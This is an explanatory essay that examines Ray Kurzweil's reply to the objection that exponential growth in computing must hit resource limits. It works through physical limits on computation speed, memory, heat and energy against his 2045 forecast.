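# Kurzweil's reply to the "criticism from Malthus": must exponential growth in computing hit a limit?

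## The objection from Malthus and Kurzweil's answer

The "criticism from Malthus" is the objection that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially, because every exponential trend eventually runs out of the resources that sustain it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave the objection that name in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the book, he forecasts that by 2045 machine intelligence will have surpassed human intelligence by so much that it transforms human life. He calls this event the Singularity and bases its date on the growth of computing power. In a brief answer to the objection in chapter 9, he agrees that computing has limits but thinks they are too far off to prevent the changes he expects.

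The English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while the food supply grows only arithmetically, adding the same amount each time. If both start at 1, and the population doubles every generation while the food supply gains one unit, then after eight generations the population is 256 and the food supply is 9. Malthus expected famine, disease and war to cut the population back unless people chose to have fewer children first. His critics have long replied that better farming raised the food supply far more than he allowed for, and part of Kurzweil's answer about computing is similar.

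Kurzweil's forecast rests on price-performance, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. He measures it in calculations per second (cps) per $1,000. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The two need not grow together. A chip with twice the transistors at twice the price fits Moore's law, but its buyer gets no more transistors per dollar. Price-performance was also rising long before chips existed. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. The end of Moore's law would therefore not refute his forecast unless price-performance stalled too.

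### Exponential growth and S-curves

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. Logistic growth looks the same at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, tracing an S-curve. A quantity x that grows exponentially at rate r obeys dx/dt = rx. The logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), adds a factor for the ceiling K. While x is tiny compared with K, this factor is almost exactly 1, so the two curves are nearly indistinguishable.

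If a quantity starts at 1 and follows an S-curve with ceiling K, its value is D ÷ (1 + (D − 1)/K), where D is the value it would have if it doubled every two years with no ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 32,767 |
| 40 | 1.05 million | 512,000 | 1.05 million |
| 50 | 33.6 million | 971,000 | 32.5 million |
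| 60 | 1.07 billion | 999,000 | 518 million |

At year 20, after ten doublings, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 0.1 per cent below the pure exponential. No real record of computer prices is precise enough to show a gap that small. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling, and a smooth past trend, which Kurzweil often cites, is weak evidence that the ceiling is high.

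Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) makes the critics' case from world population and oil production, which both grew explosively and then slowed. It also cites a 2005 interview in which Moore said that his own trend could not hold indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials". Examples like these give good reason to expect a ceiling for computing, but they do not show how high it is.

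The table also shows that a higher ceiling adds little time. The quantity reaches half of a one-million ceiling after about 40 years and half of a one-billion ceiling after about 60. The thousandfold increase adds only 20 years because it amounts to ten doublings. Kurzweil uses the same arithmetic to defend his forecast. He writes that underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand would delay the Singularity by about eight years, and underestimating it by a factor of a billion would delay it by about twenty-one.

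### What chapter 9 says

Critics, as Kurzweil summarizes them, argue that exponential trends run out of resources, so nobody should extrapolate them indefinitely. They add that the very dense computers he forecasts would need more energy than anyone could supply, and would in any case be "as hot as the sun".

He then presents the critics' best examples. Rabbits arriving in Australia multiply until the land can support no more. A microbe multiplies inside an animal until the body can no longer sustain it, the immune system responds or the host dies. Even human population growth is slowing. Kurzweil agrees that information technology faces a comparable limit, but says the "profound transformations" he forecasts will come first.

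Three claims support that answer. In one, Kurzweil holds that a bit of computation needs so little matter and energy that computing still has vast room to grow before it reaches a physical limit. He puts that limit at about 10⁴² cps for a kilogram of matter that stays cool, and at least 10⁷⁰ cps for the solar system.

Kurzweil also considers whether energy and heat could limit computing. He argues that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, would need energy only to transmit results and correct errors. He also calculates that 0.03 per cent of the sunlight striking the Earth would meet the world's total energy demand in 2030, which he projects at thirty trillion watts.

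Kurzweil accepts that every paradigm, his term for a generation of computing technology, runs into its own limit. He argues that each time a limit approached, it drew research money and interest towards a replacement. Computing has changed paradigm four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits built at the molecular scale to come next. His law of accelerating returns is the general thesis that information technologies improve exponentially across successive paradigms.

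The answer needs all three claims. The physical ceiling and the energy argument show at most that growth could continue. Only the succession of technologies gives a reason to think that it will continue, and on schedule. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, recounts how the top speed of human travel rose exponentially as trains, cars, aircraft and rockets followed one another. The rise ended in May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, about 0.004 per cent of the speed of light. Much higher speeds were physically possible, but no new technology arrived to reach them. The parallel is imperfect, since few customers want to travel faster than Apollo 10 and a great many want cheaper computation, but it shows that a distant physical ceiling does not by itself guarantee continued growth.

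Kurzweil had already made the succession argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He reported that chip companies expected another fifteen to twenty years of Moore's law, after which "this paradigm will break down", but replied that exponential growth in computing was older than the chip and did not depend on it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he discussed the example of rabbits in a new habitat and explained why he thought technology was different. He wrote that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded" and named two, neither of them physical: the growing power of the tools each stage provides for the next, and the variety of the surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He treated matter and energy separately, as "a valid issue" that would begin to matter within a couple of centuries.

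The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW for some constant c, which is the equation for exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which makes the growth faster still. The model has no term for the limit that critics say growth must reach, so it cannot be used to predict when growth would slow. The case for a distant limit therefore has to come entirely from outside the model.

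### How much growth the answer has to protect

Kurzweil needs exponential growth in computing to last only until the Singularity, and his book estimates the capacity it will have reached by then. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps) by the mid-2040s, and he assumes the world will then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's spending would buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps. He estimates a human brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ cps and rounds the population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ cps for all human brains together. The computers built in a single year would have a billion times that capacity.

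AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of this calculation, finds gaps in it. Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of human brains, when he should use the total stock of computers. This matters little if computers last only a few years. His choice of threshold matters more. On his own figures, yearly production matches the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, and he gives no clear reason why the transformation should wait until production is a billion times greater. If a smaller factor were enough, his answer to Malthus would only have to show that growth can continue to that lower level. His stated target is 10³⁵ cps a year by 2045.

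His estimate for the solar system is 10³⁵ times larger than that, so the target is far below the limit, but the pace is harder to achieve. When Kurzweil wrote, $1,000 bought roughly 10⁹ cps. Reaching 10²⁶ takes about 56 doublings, or one every eight and a half months for forty years. He put the doubling time in 2005 at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking. If it stayed at a year, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until around 2060. To meet the 2045 date, growth must therefore accelerate, and a modest slowdown would miss it even if computing never came near a physical limit.

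### The claim that growth never ends

Critics often accuse Kurzweil of believing that exponential growth lasts forever. *Machines of Loving Grace* says "the crucial flaw at the heart of Kurzweil's argument" is that all resources are finite, and objects to extrapolating exponential trends "indefinitely into the future", though the same chapter later grants that he knows exponential growth turns into S-curves. *Appendix L*, an undated web page about Kurzweil, also objects to indefinite projection and compares the doubling to a nuclear chain reaction. West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2013) makes the broadest version of the objection. It takes the singularity to mean "infinite technological power" and objects that science places external limits on technology.

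Kurzweil had conceded in print, well before any of these dates, that computing has limits. In chapter 9 of his book, he writes that Moore's law will end within two decades, and that the limits on information technology as a whole exist but are "not very limiting". In chapter 6, he projects that a trillion dollars will buy about 10⁶⁹ calculations per second by 2100, which is within a factor of ten of his estimate of the entire solar system's capacity. Further growth would have to spread to other stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, that would take billions of years, so he expects exponential growth in computing to "hit a wall" in the twenty-second century. Nearly every number in that passage is open to doubt, but he clearly predicts that the growth will stop.

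Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and in his 2001 essay he predicts that progress will "appear to explode into infinity" from the viewpoint of unaided humans, though he adds that the growth rates "remain finite". In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he considers equations under which knowledge would become infinite at a definite date, such as dW/dt = W², where W is knowledge. He sets these equations aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". The objection from Malthus rests on the same premise that resources are finite.

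He returned to the point when the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book's treatment of exponential growth in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his singularity metaphor comes from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. Densities there are large but finite, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He agreed with Kelly that an exponential curve is smooth and has no special point, but argued that its effect on the world changes along the way. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. The doubling from 10 million to 20 million had far larger consequences, though the curve looked identical.

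In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also gives a rule for extending a trend. A straight line on a chart can be extended into the future only if the chart plots the quantity on a logarithmic scale against linear time, and the paradigms needed to sustain the trend "are available and will not saturate". By that rule, a paradigm that saturated with no replacement ready would refute Kurzweil, but the existence of a finite limit does not.

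## How much a kilogram of matter could compute

Kurzweil takes his physical limit on computing from Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT. In his 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if it were limited only by the laws of physics. He called this imaginary machine the "ultimate laptop". Its energy limits its speed, and its entropy, which measures how many different states it can be in, limits its memory.

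### The speed limit

When a computer flips a bit from 0 to 1, it moves to a state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one. In quantum mechanics, this change takes a minimum time, which is shorter for systems with more energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that this minimum is πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

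Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, give a proof that needs only one inequality from trigonometry. The starting state is a combination of states with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Over a time t, each component only rotates, through an angle Eₙt/ħ. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is a complex number whose real part is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and whose imaginary part is minus the sum of pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). If the two states are perfectly distinguishable, the overlap is zero, so both sums are zero.

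The inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) holds for all x ≥ 0. We can substitute x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and sum over all the energies. The cosine and sine sums vanish and the energies average to E, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ. Rearranging gives t ≥ πħ/2E, the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

If every logical operation takes the computer to a state distinguishable from the previous one, a computer with energy E performs at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One joule allows about 6 × 10³³. Lloyd assumed the ultimate laptop could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², which for one kilogram is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. This gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Adding processors does not raise the limit, because a million logic gates sharing the energy equally would each run a million times slower than one gate using all of it.

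A limit on computing speed does not follow directly from the theorem. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a counterexample, a quantum system that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states. Part of the system is a clock that records how far the computation has got. The clock holds a wave spread over as many steps as the whole computation has, so moving forward by one step barely changes the overall state. A wave that broad also needs very little energy. For a given energy, the machine's speed grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

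The simplest version of the clock needs one quantum bit for every step, so more steps take more space. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast signals travel. The ultimate laptop has a fixed size, so it very plausibly has some limit, but the figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second no longer follows from its energy. This does not hurt Kurzweil's argument, because it weakens the case for a ceiling and gives no reason to think the ceiling is lower.

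### Memory, errors and power

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. To estimate the largest possible N, Lloyd imagined the whole kilogram converted into radiation that fills the litre. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The estimate does not depend much on the details of particle physics, because ten thousand times as many kinds of low-mass particle would raise it only tenfold.

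Lloyd wrote that the memory of such a machine would resemble "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The machine would also have to remove its errors, which he supposed it would radiate through its surface. At the machine's temperature, the surface can carry off about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second. The machine performs about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, so no more than about one in 10¹⁰ can go wrong. Even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd inferred that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

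*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) suggests that errors are a harder problem than Lloyd's earlier estimate implied. It keeps the speed limit, expressed as 2Et/πħ operations in a time t, and adds the bits needed to correct errors. Correction uses up blank bits, and the number needed grows with the length of the computation, however rare the errors are. At an error rate of ε per step, each step uses about ε log₂(1/ε) bits. The logarithm appears because the correction must also identify which operation failed. If one operation in 10¹⁰ fails, each error takes about 33 bits to correct, where Lloyd's earlier estimate allowed one. By the newer count, the ultimate laptop could tolerate only about one error in 3 × 10¹¹ operations.

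Kurzweil reports the explosion and remarks that the laptop would need "careful packaging". He nevertheless expects engineers to get "very close to the ultimate limits". He argues that a civilization that has reached 10⁴² cps per kilogram will be intelligent enough to work out how to reach 10⁴³, then 10⁴⁴, and so on, with the same argument applying at every step. The argument is weak because it would apply equally at 10⁵⁰, where his own figures make the next step impossible. Getting from 10⁴² to 10⁵⁰ depends on controlling matter as it turns into energy, and Lloyd thought it unlikely that anyone would reach the limit.

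### The cold computer

Kurzweil's reply to Malthus relies mainly on his "cold" computer, a kilogram of ordinary matter that gives off little heat, and does not need the exploding laptop. He calculates the cold computer's speed by multiplying the number of atoms in a kilogram (about 10²⁵), the number of bits each atom stores (about 100), and the number of times each bit can change per second (10¹⁵), which gives 10⁴² cps.

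Lloyd had made the same calculation for ordinary matter, assuming one bit per atomic nucleus, and got 10⁴⁰. Kurzweil's extra factor of 100 comes from an experiment at the University of Oklahoma, which he describes as storing 1,024 bits in a single molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms. That would be 54 bits per hydrogen atom. The molecule also contains 18 carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, so the average over all its atoms is 27 bits, well short of 100.

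The experiment does not support even 27. In *NMR molecular photography*, Khitrin, Ermakov and Fung (2002) used a liquid crystal in a strong magnetic field, where the nucleus of each hydrogen atom, a single proton, behaves like a tiny magnet that can point up or down. They assigned a radio frequency to each of the 1,024 squares in a 32 × 32 picture and combined the frequencies of the dark squares into a one-second pulse, leaving out those of the light squares. The pulse imprinted its pattern on the protons. A second pulse then brought out one row of the picture as a set of peaks in the sample's signal, and they repeated the procedure for every row.

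Khitrin and colleagues' experiment stored 1,024 bits in the sample as a whole. They wrote that the information was recorded on the protons of a single molecule, but they also explained that every other molecule in the sample held an identical copy, that they needed a sample of ordinary size to read anything, and that the signal faded in about a tenth of a second. No one could have recovered the picture from one molecule. By the rule Lloyd uses, 19 magnets with two positions each can store 19 bits. The other thousand or so bits were in the heights of the peaks, which can be measured only by averaging over an enormous number of identical molecules.

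As a fallback, Kurzweil cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg that a hydrogen atom could in principle store about four million bits, though he concedes that nobody has demonstrated such densities. But more bits would not make the computer faster, because the speed limit depends on energy. A bit that flips 10¹⁵ times a second needs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or one electronvolt, which Reilly and Lloyd give as the typical energy of a covalent chemical bond. Ordinary matter can therefore power only about one bit per atom at that rate, which is the number Lloyd uses.

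If each atom held a hundred bits that flipped independently at the same rate, it would need a hundred electronvolts. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes only 13.6 electronvolts. A kilogram of matter with a hundred electronvolts available per atom would be a plasma holding as much energy as 40 kilograms of TNT. The cold computer cannot reach 10⁴² cps in this way and still be ordinary matter.

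Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ is the better figure, though it is an estimate of what physics permits, without a design for achieving it. It assumes that engineers can use nearly every atom as a separate bit. Getting data in and out would also be slow. Lloyd noted that a machine with 10²³ bits of memory would need thousands of years to read through them once, one after another, at 10¹² bits a second.

### From the solar system to the universe

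Kurzweil assumes that computers will use 0.05 per cent of the solar system's mass, or about 10²⁷ kilograms. At 10⁴² cps per kilogram this comes to 10⁶⁹ cps, though he writes "at least 10⁷⁰" in chapter 9. Using Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter instead gives 10⁶⁷ cps. The assumed mass is also generous, because by Kurzweil's own inventory everything outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium comes to 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. Most of the computer would therefore have to be made of those two gases or of material taken from the Sun.

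Two more detailed designs in chapter 6, both of which Sandberg analysed, are far slower per kilogram. Zeus, a solid computer made of nearly twice the Earth's mass in diamond-like carbon, would reach 10⁶¹ cps, or 10³⁶ per kilogram. Uranos, a set of nested shells around the Sun with about a tenth of Zeus's mass, would reach 10⁵¹ cps, or 10²⁷ per kilogram, which is fifteen powers of ten below the cold computer.

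Kurzweil then multiplies 10⁷⁰ by the 10²⁰ stars he counts in the universe to get 10⁹⁰ cps, which he wrongly says "matches Seth Lloyd's independent analysis". Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can store 10⁹⁰ bits and can have performed 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Kurzweil is therefore comparing a speed with an amount of memory. Dividing 10¹²⁰ operations by the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, gives a speed of roughly 10¹⁰² operations a second. This is about a trillion times Kurzweil's figure, so Lloyd's analysis allows for more computing than Kurzweil claims, but it doesn't confirm his number.

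### How much matter the 2045 target needs

None of these errors undermines Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. At Lloyd's figure of 10⁴⁰ cps, one kilogram would supply 100,000 times the 2045 target of 10³⁵ cps. The table shows how large a computer the target would require under each estimate. The last row is Kurzweil's more conservative example, a mechanical computer designed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that calculates by sliding molecular rods.

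| Design | Speed | Amount needed for 10³⁵ cps |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 10⁴² cps per kilogram | 0.1 milligrams |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ cps per kilogram | 10 milligrams |
| Zeus | 10³⁶ cps per kilogram | 100 grams |
| Uranos | 10²⁷ cps per kilogram | 100,000 tonnes |
| Drexler's computer | 10²¹ cps per cubic centimetre | 0.1 cubic kilometres |

Correcting the hundredfold error in the cold computer raises the requirement from a tenth of a milligram to ten milligrams, which does not affect the conclusion. The choice of design matters much more. With Drexler's machine, the world would have to build a tenth of a cubic kilometre of molecular machinery every year. The trillion dollars that Kurzweil allows would cover this only if each cubic centimetre, with its trillion processors, cost one cent to make. That is physically possible, but the laws of physics do not make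 it likely. Lloyd did not use his limits to forecast growth. He called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and expected it to break down at some point.

### Growth at the speed of light

The ceiling starts to matter once computers have used up the solar system and have to spread to other stars. If nothing travels faster than light, an expanding civilization can at best fill a sphere whose radius grows by one light year every year. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so between the tenth and the hundredth year the volume grows a thousandfold, while a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10²⁷.

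A supply that grows with the cube of time grows much faster than Malthus's food supply, but as in his argument, exponential demand eventually exceeds it. Even cubic growth is optimistic, because the Milky Way is a disc roughly a thousand light years thick. Once an expanding sphere is wider than the disc is thick, it takes in mostly empty space above and below.

The expansion of the universe sets a final limit. Because the expansion is accelerating, sufficiently distant galaxies recede faster than light and nobody can ever reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilization could collect by sending out machines at nearly the speed of light to beam energy home. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can never send a signal back, so only one eighth of the volume is usable. The expansion also stretches the returning light,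 which reduces its energy by another factor of eight. The civilization could collect a total of about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The accelerating expansion also fills space with extremely faint radiation, and cooling a computer below the temperature of that radiation would take a constant supply of energy. Processing each bit therefore takes a minimum amount of energy, and the collected energy is enough for at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future. Krauss and Starkman concluded that no civilization can sustain Moore's law for more than 600 years, which is about how long a count that doubles every eighteen months would take to grow from a single bit to that total. But in his paper on the universe, Lloyd estimated that all the computers ever built had already performed at most about 10³¹ operations. Starting from there, doubling every eighteen months would use up the total in about 440 years.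 The speed of light would slow the growth centuries before that.

Kurzweil acknowledges the problem. He would bet that people will find a way around the speed of light within a couple of hundred years, though he calls this speculation and leaves it out of his forecasts for this century. He raises the possibility that the speed of light can change. A higher speed would not be enough, because the volume within reach at any fixed speed still grows only as the cube of time. Travelling a thousand times faster would multiply that volume by a billion, but a quantity that doubles every year grows by the same factor in thirty years. He also suggests wormholes, shortcuts through space that the equations of general relativity allow. They could in principle remove the limit by making distance irrelevant, but nobody has ever observed one.

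## Whether energy and heat set a lower limit

Kurzweil's critics say that computers as dense as those he forecasts would run as hot as the Sun. Whether they are right depends largely on how often such a computer loses information, because losing information is the only part of computing that has to release heat.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that only operations that lose information must release energy. As Reilly and Lloyd explain, the laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states can never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference between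 the two cases must pass into the surroundings as heat.

A box containing one gas molecule shows how much heat erasing a bit must release. The molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half, with a partition between them. The bit is erased by removing the partition and pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. In a volume V, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up that pressure as the volume halves gives the work done by the piston, kT ln 2, all of which leaves as heat if the temperature stays constant. This amount is Landauer's limit, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

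Refrigeration does not get around the limit. Erasing a bit at −269°C takes 72 times less energy than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from −269°C to room temperature, so the total is the same. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and uses about five times the minimum energy to flip. The energy used for refrigeration offsets a good part of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

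### Computing without erasing

An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three pairs of inputs give 0, so nobody can work out the inputs from an output of 0, and the gate has lost information. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described gates that lose no information. The Toffoli gate passes two bits, A and B, through unchanged and flips a third bit, C, only if A and B are both 1.

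| A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

If C starts at 0, it ends as A AND B. No two rows on the right are the same, so the gate loses no information, and applying it again restores the original bits. Toffoli gates are enough to build any computation.

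A long program run on reversible gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing those would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a solution in 1973. The computer copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing it. The simplest version doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results until the program has run backwards.

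Kurzweil writes that computation "appears to require no energy", apart from sending out results and correcting errors. Output adds little, because most programs compute far more than they output. Correcting an error releases heat because the computer has to erase the wrong bit. In chapter 9 he mistakenly adds that the heat from each computation is "immediately recycled to fuel the next computation". Energy that has become heat at the temperature of its surroundings can no longer do work. A reversible computer saves energy by not turning it into heat.

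He also cites an ordinary rock as evidence that computing need not use energy. He estimates that its atoms together change state 10⁴² times a second, yet the rock needs no power and stays cool. But the rock's changes are random, and nothing has to correct them. A computer whose atoms changed as constantly would have to keep them in order, and the example doesn't show how much energy that would take.

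### The heat of the cold computer

Kurzweil takes one error in 10¹⁰ operations as an example and concedes that reversible computing would then cut energy use by a factor of 10¹⁰ without eliminating it. He never calculates the remaining heat, but it can be estimated from his figures and Landauer's limit. At 10⁴² calculations a second, his one-litre cold computer would make 10³² errors a second, and correcting them would release about 290 gigawatts of heat if each correction erases one bit. The critics are right at that error rate, because a cube of that size could radiate so much heat only if its surface were at nearly 100,000 kelvin, about seventeen times as hot as the surface of the Sun.

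Reilly and Lloyd calculate that correcting an error at this rate takes about 33 bits rather than one, which raises the heat to nearly ten terawatts. Replacing Kurzweil's 10⁴² with Lloyd's better-founded 10⁴⁰ reduces the heat a hundredfold, to about 95 gigawatts, which is still far too much for a litre of ordinary matter.

To keep the 10⁴² machine near 100 watts, the error rate would have to be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ at one bit per error, or about 5 × 10⁻²² at the fuller count. Both are far below one in 10¹⁰, but physics does not obviously forbid them. If an energy barrier of height E separates a 0 from a 1, the chance that heat alone flips the bit is roughly e^(−E/kT). A barrier of 23 kT gives one error in 10¹⁰, and a barrier of 45 kT, a little over one electronvolt, gives 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Doubling the barrier squares the error rate, and a reversible machine could in principle recover the energy it uses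 for the barrier. But heat is not the only source of errors. Kurzweil notes that faster oscillation causes more of them, and his machine flips every bit 10¹⁵ times a second. It is unknown whether anything could run that fast and that accurately.

### The power needed for 2045

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity depends on one year's production of computers reaching 10³⁵ cps, not on the cold computer. He gives no estimate of the power these computers would draw. If each calculation erases one bit, Landauer's limit sets a minimum of about 290 terawatts. He projected thirty terawatts for all human energy use in 2030, so the computers built in one year would need nearly ten times that. The total would be higher still, because real calculations erase many bits and machines from earlier years would also be running.

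Today's consumption is tiny by comparison. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's supply, according to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026). That is an average of 47 gigawatts, about a six-thousandth of 290 terawatts. Demand is rising quickly. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported another surge. It warned in November that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

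Kurzweil's claim that 0.03 per cent of sunlight would meet demand for power in 2030 is about right. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts. Some 95,000 terawatts reach the ground, and 0.03 per cent of that is 28 terawatts. But the 0.03 per cent counts only the energy that solar panels put out. Typical panels turn about a fifth of the light they receive into electricity, so they would have to cover about 800,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Turkey, before allowing for gaps between them or losses in storage.

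On the same assumptions, generating 290 terawatts would take an area of panels about the size of Australia. That is physically possible, but Kurzweil's budget is too small for it. Running at 290 terawatts for a year uses 2.5 × 10¹⁵ kilowatt-hours. If the whole trillion dollars he allows for computation went on electricity, leaving nothing for computers, it would cover a price of only 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. His forecast therefore depends on reversible computing, even if every other part of the machine is perfect.

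### How far ordinary chips can improve

Ordinary chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that one logical operation in a 5-nanometre transistor, a recent type, uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, 35,000 times the limit.

For decades, chips became more efficient almost automatically as they shrank. In 1974, Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why. Switching a transistor uses about ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. If every dimension and the voltage shrink to 70 per cent, the energy per switch falls to about 34 per cent. The transistors also switch 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many fit into the same area. Multiplying 0.34 by 1.4 and by 2 gives about 1, so a new chip of the same size is faster and has twice the transistors but gives off no more heat.

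This rule, called Dennard scaling, failed around 2005. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink doubles the heat. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few gigahertz, and put several processors on each chip instead. Kurzweil anticipated this change, noting that Intel's chips were running hotter and that the company was turning to parallel processors. He argued that many slow processors use less energy than one fast one, and thought this could let energy efficiency improve as fast as price-performance.

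Energy efficiency has not improved at the rate his forecast needs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that the number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards. If $1,000 bought twice as much computation every year, the pace Kurzweil gave for 2005, while efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the power drawn by $1,000 worth of computers would grow about six thousandfold in twenty years. Electricity would cost more than the hardware long before then.

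Ho and colleagues also estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, can become. For 4-bit arithmetic, which is crude but good enough for some AI, they added up the minimum energy used in switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's limit for each switch, and a single 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in one or two decades, so they use a growing share of the energy. In current chips, a 16-bit calculation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but sending one bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000.

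Their central estimate is a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten. Reaching that limit would take between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling took 2.7 years, ordinary chips would get there in about 2044, a year before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

A newer result suggests that shrinking transistors will not be enough to keep energy efficiency doubling even every 2.7 years. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's first chip technology below one nanometre is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip it announced in 2021. At that pace, efficiency would have risen by about 260 per cent over those five years. Better circuit designs and simpler number formats would have to supply the rest.

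At Ho and colleagues' limit, 10³⁵ operations a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. This estimate counts each of Kurzweil's calculations as a single 4-bit operation, but even if that were wrong by a factor of a hundred, no plausible improvement in ordinary chips could reach the rate he forecasts.

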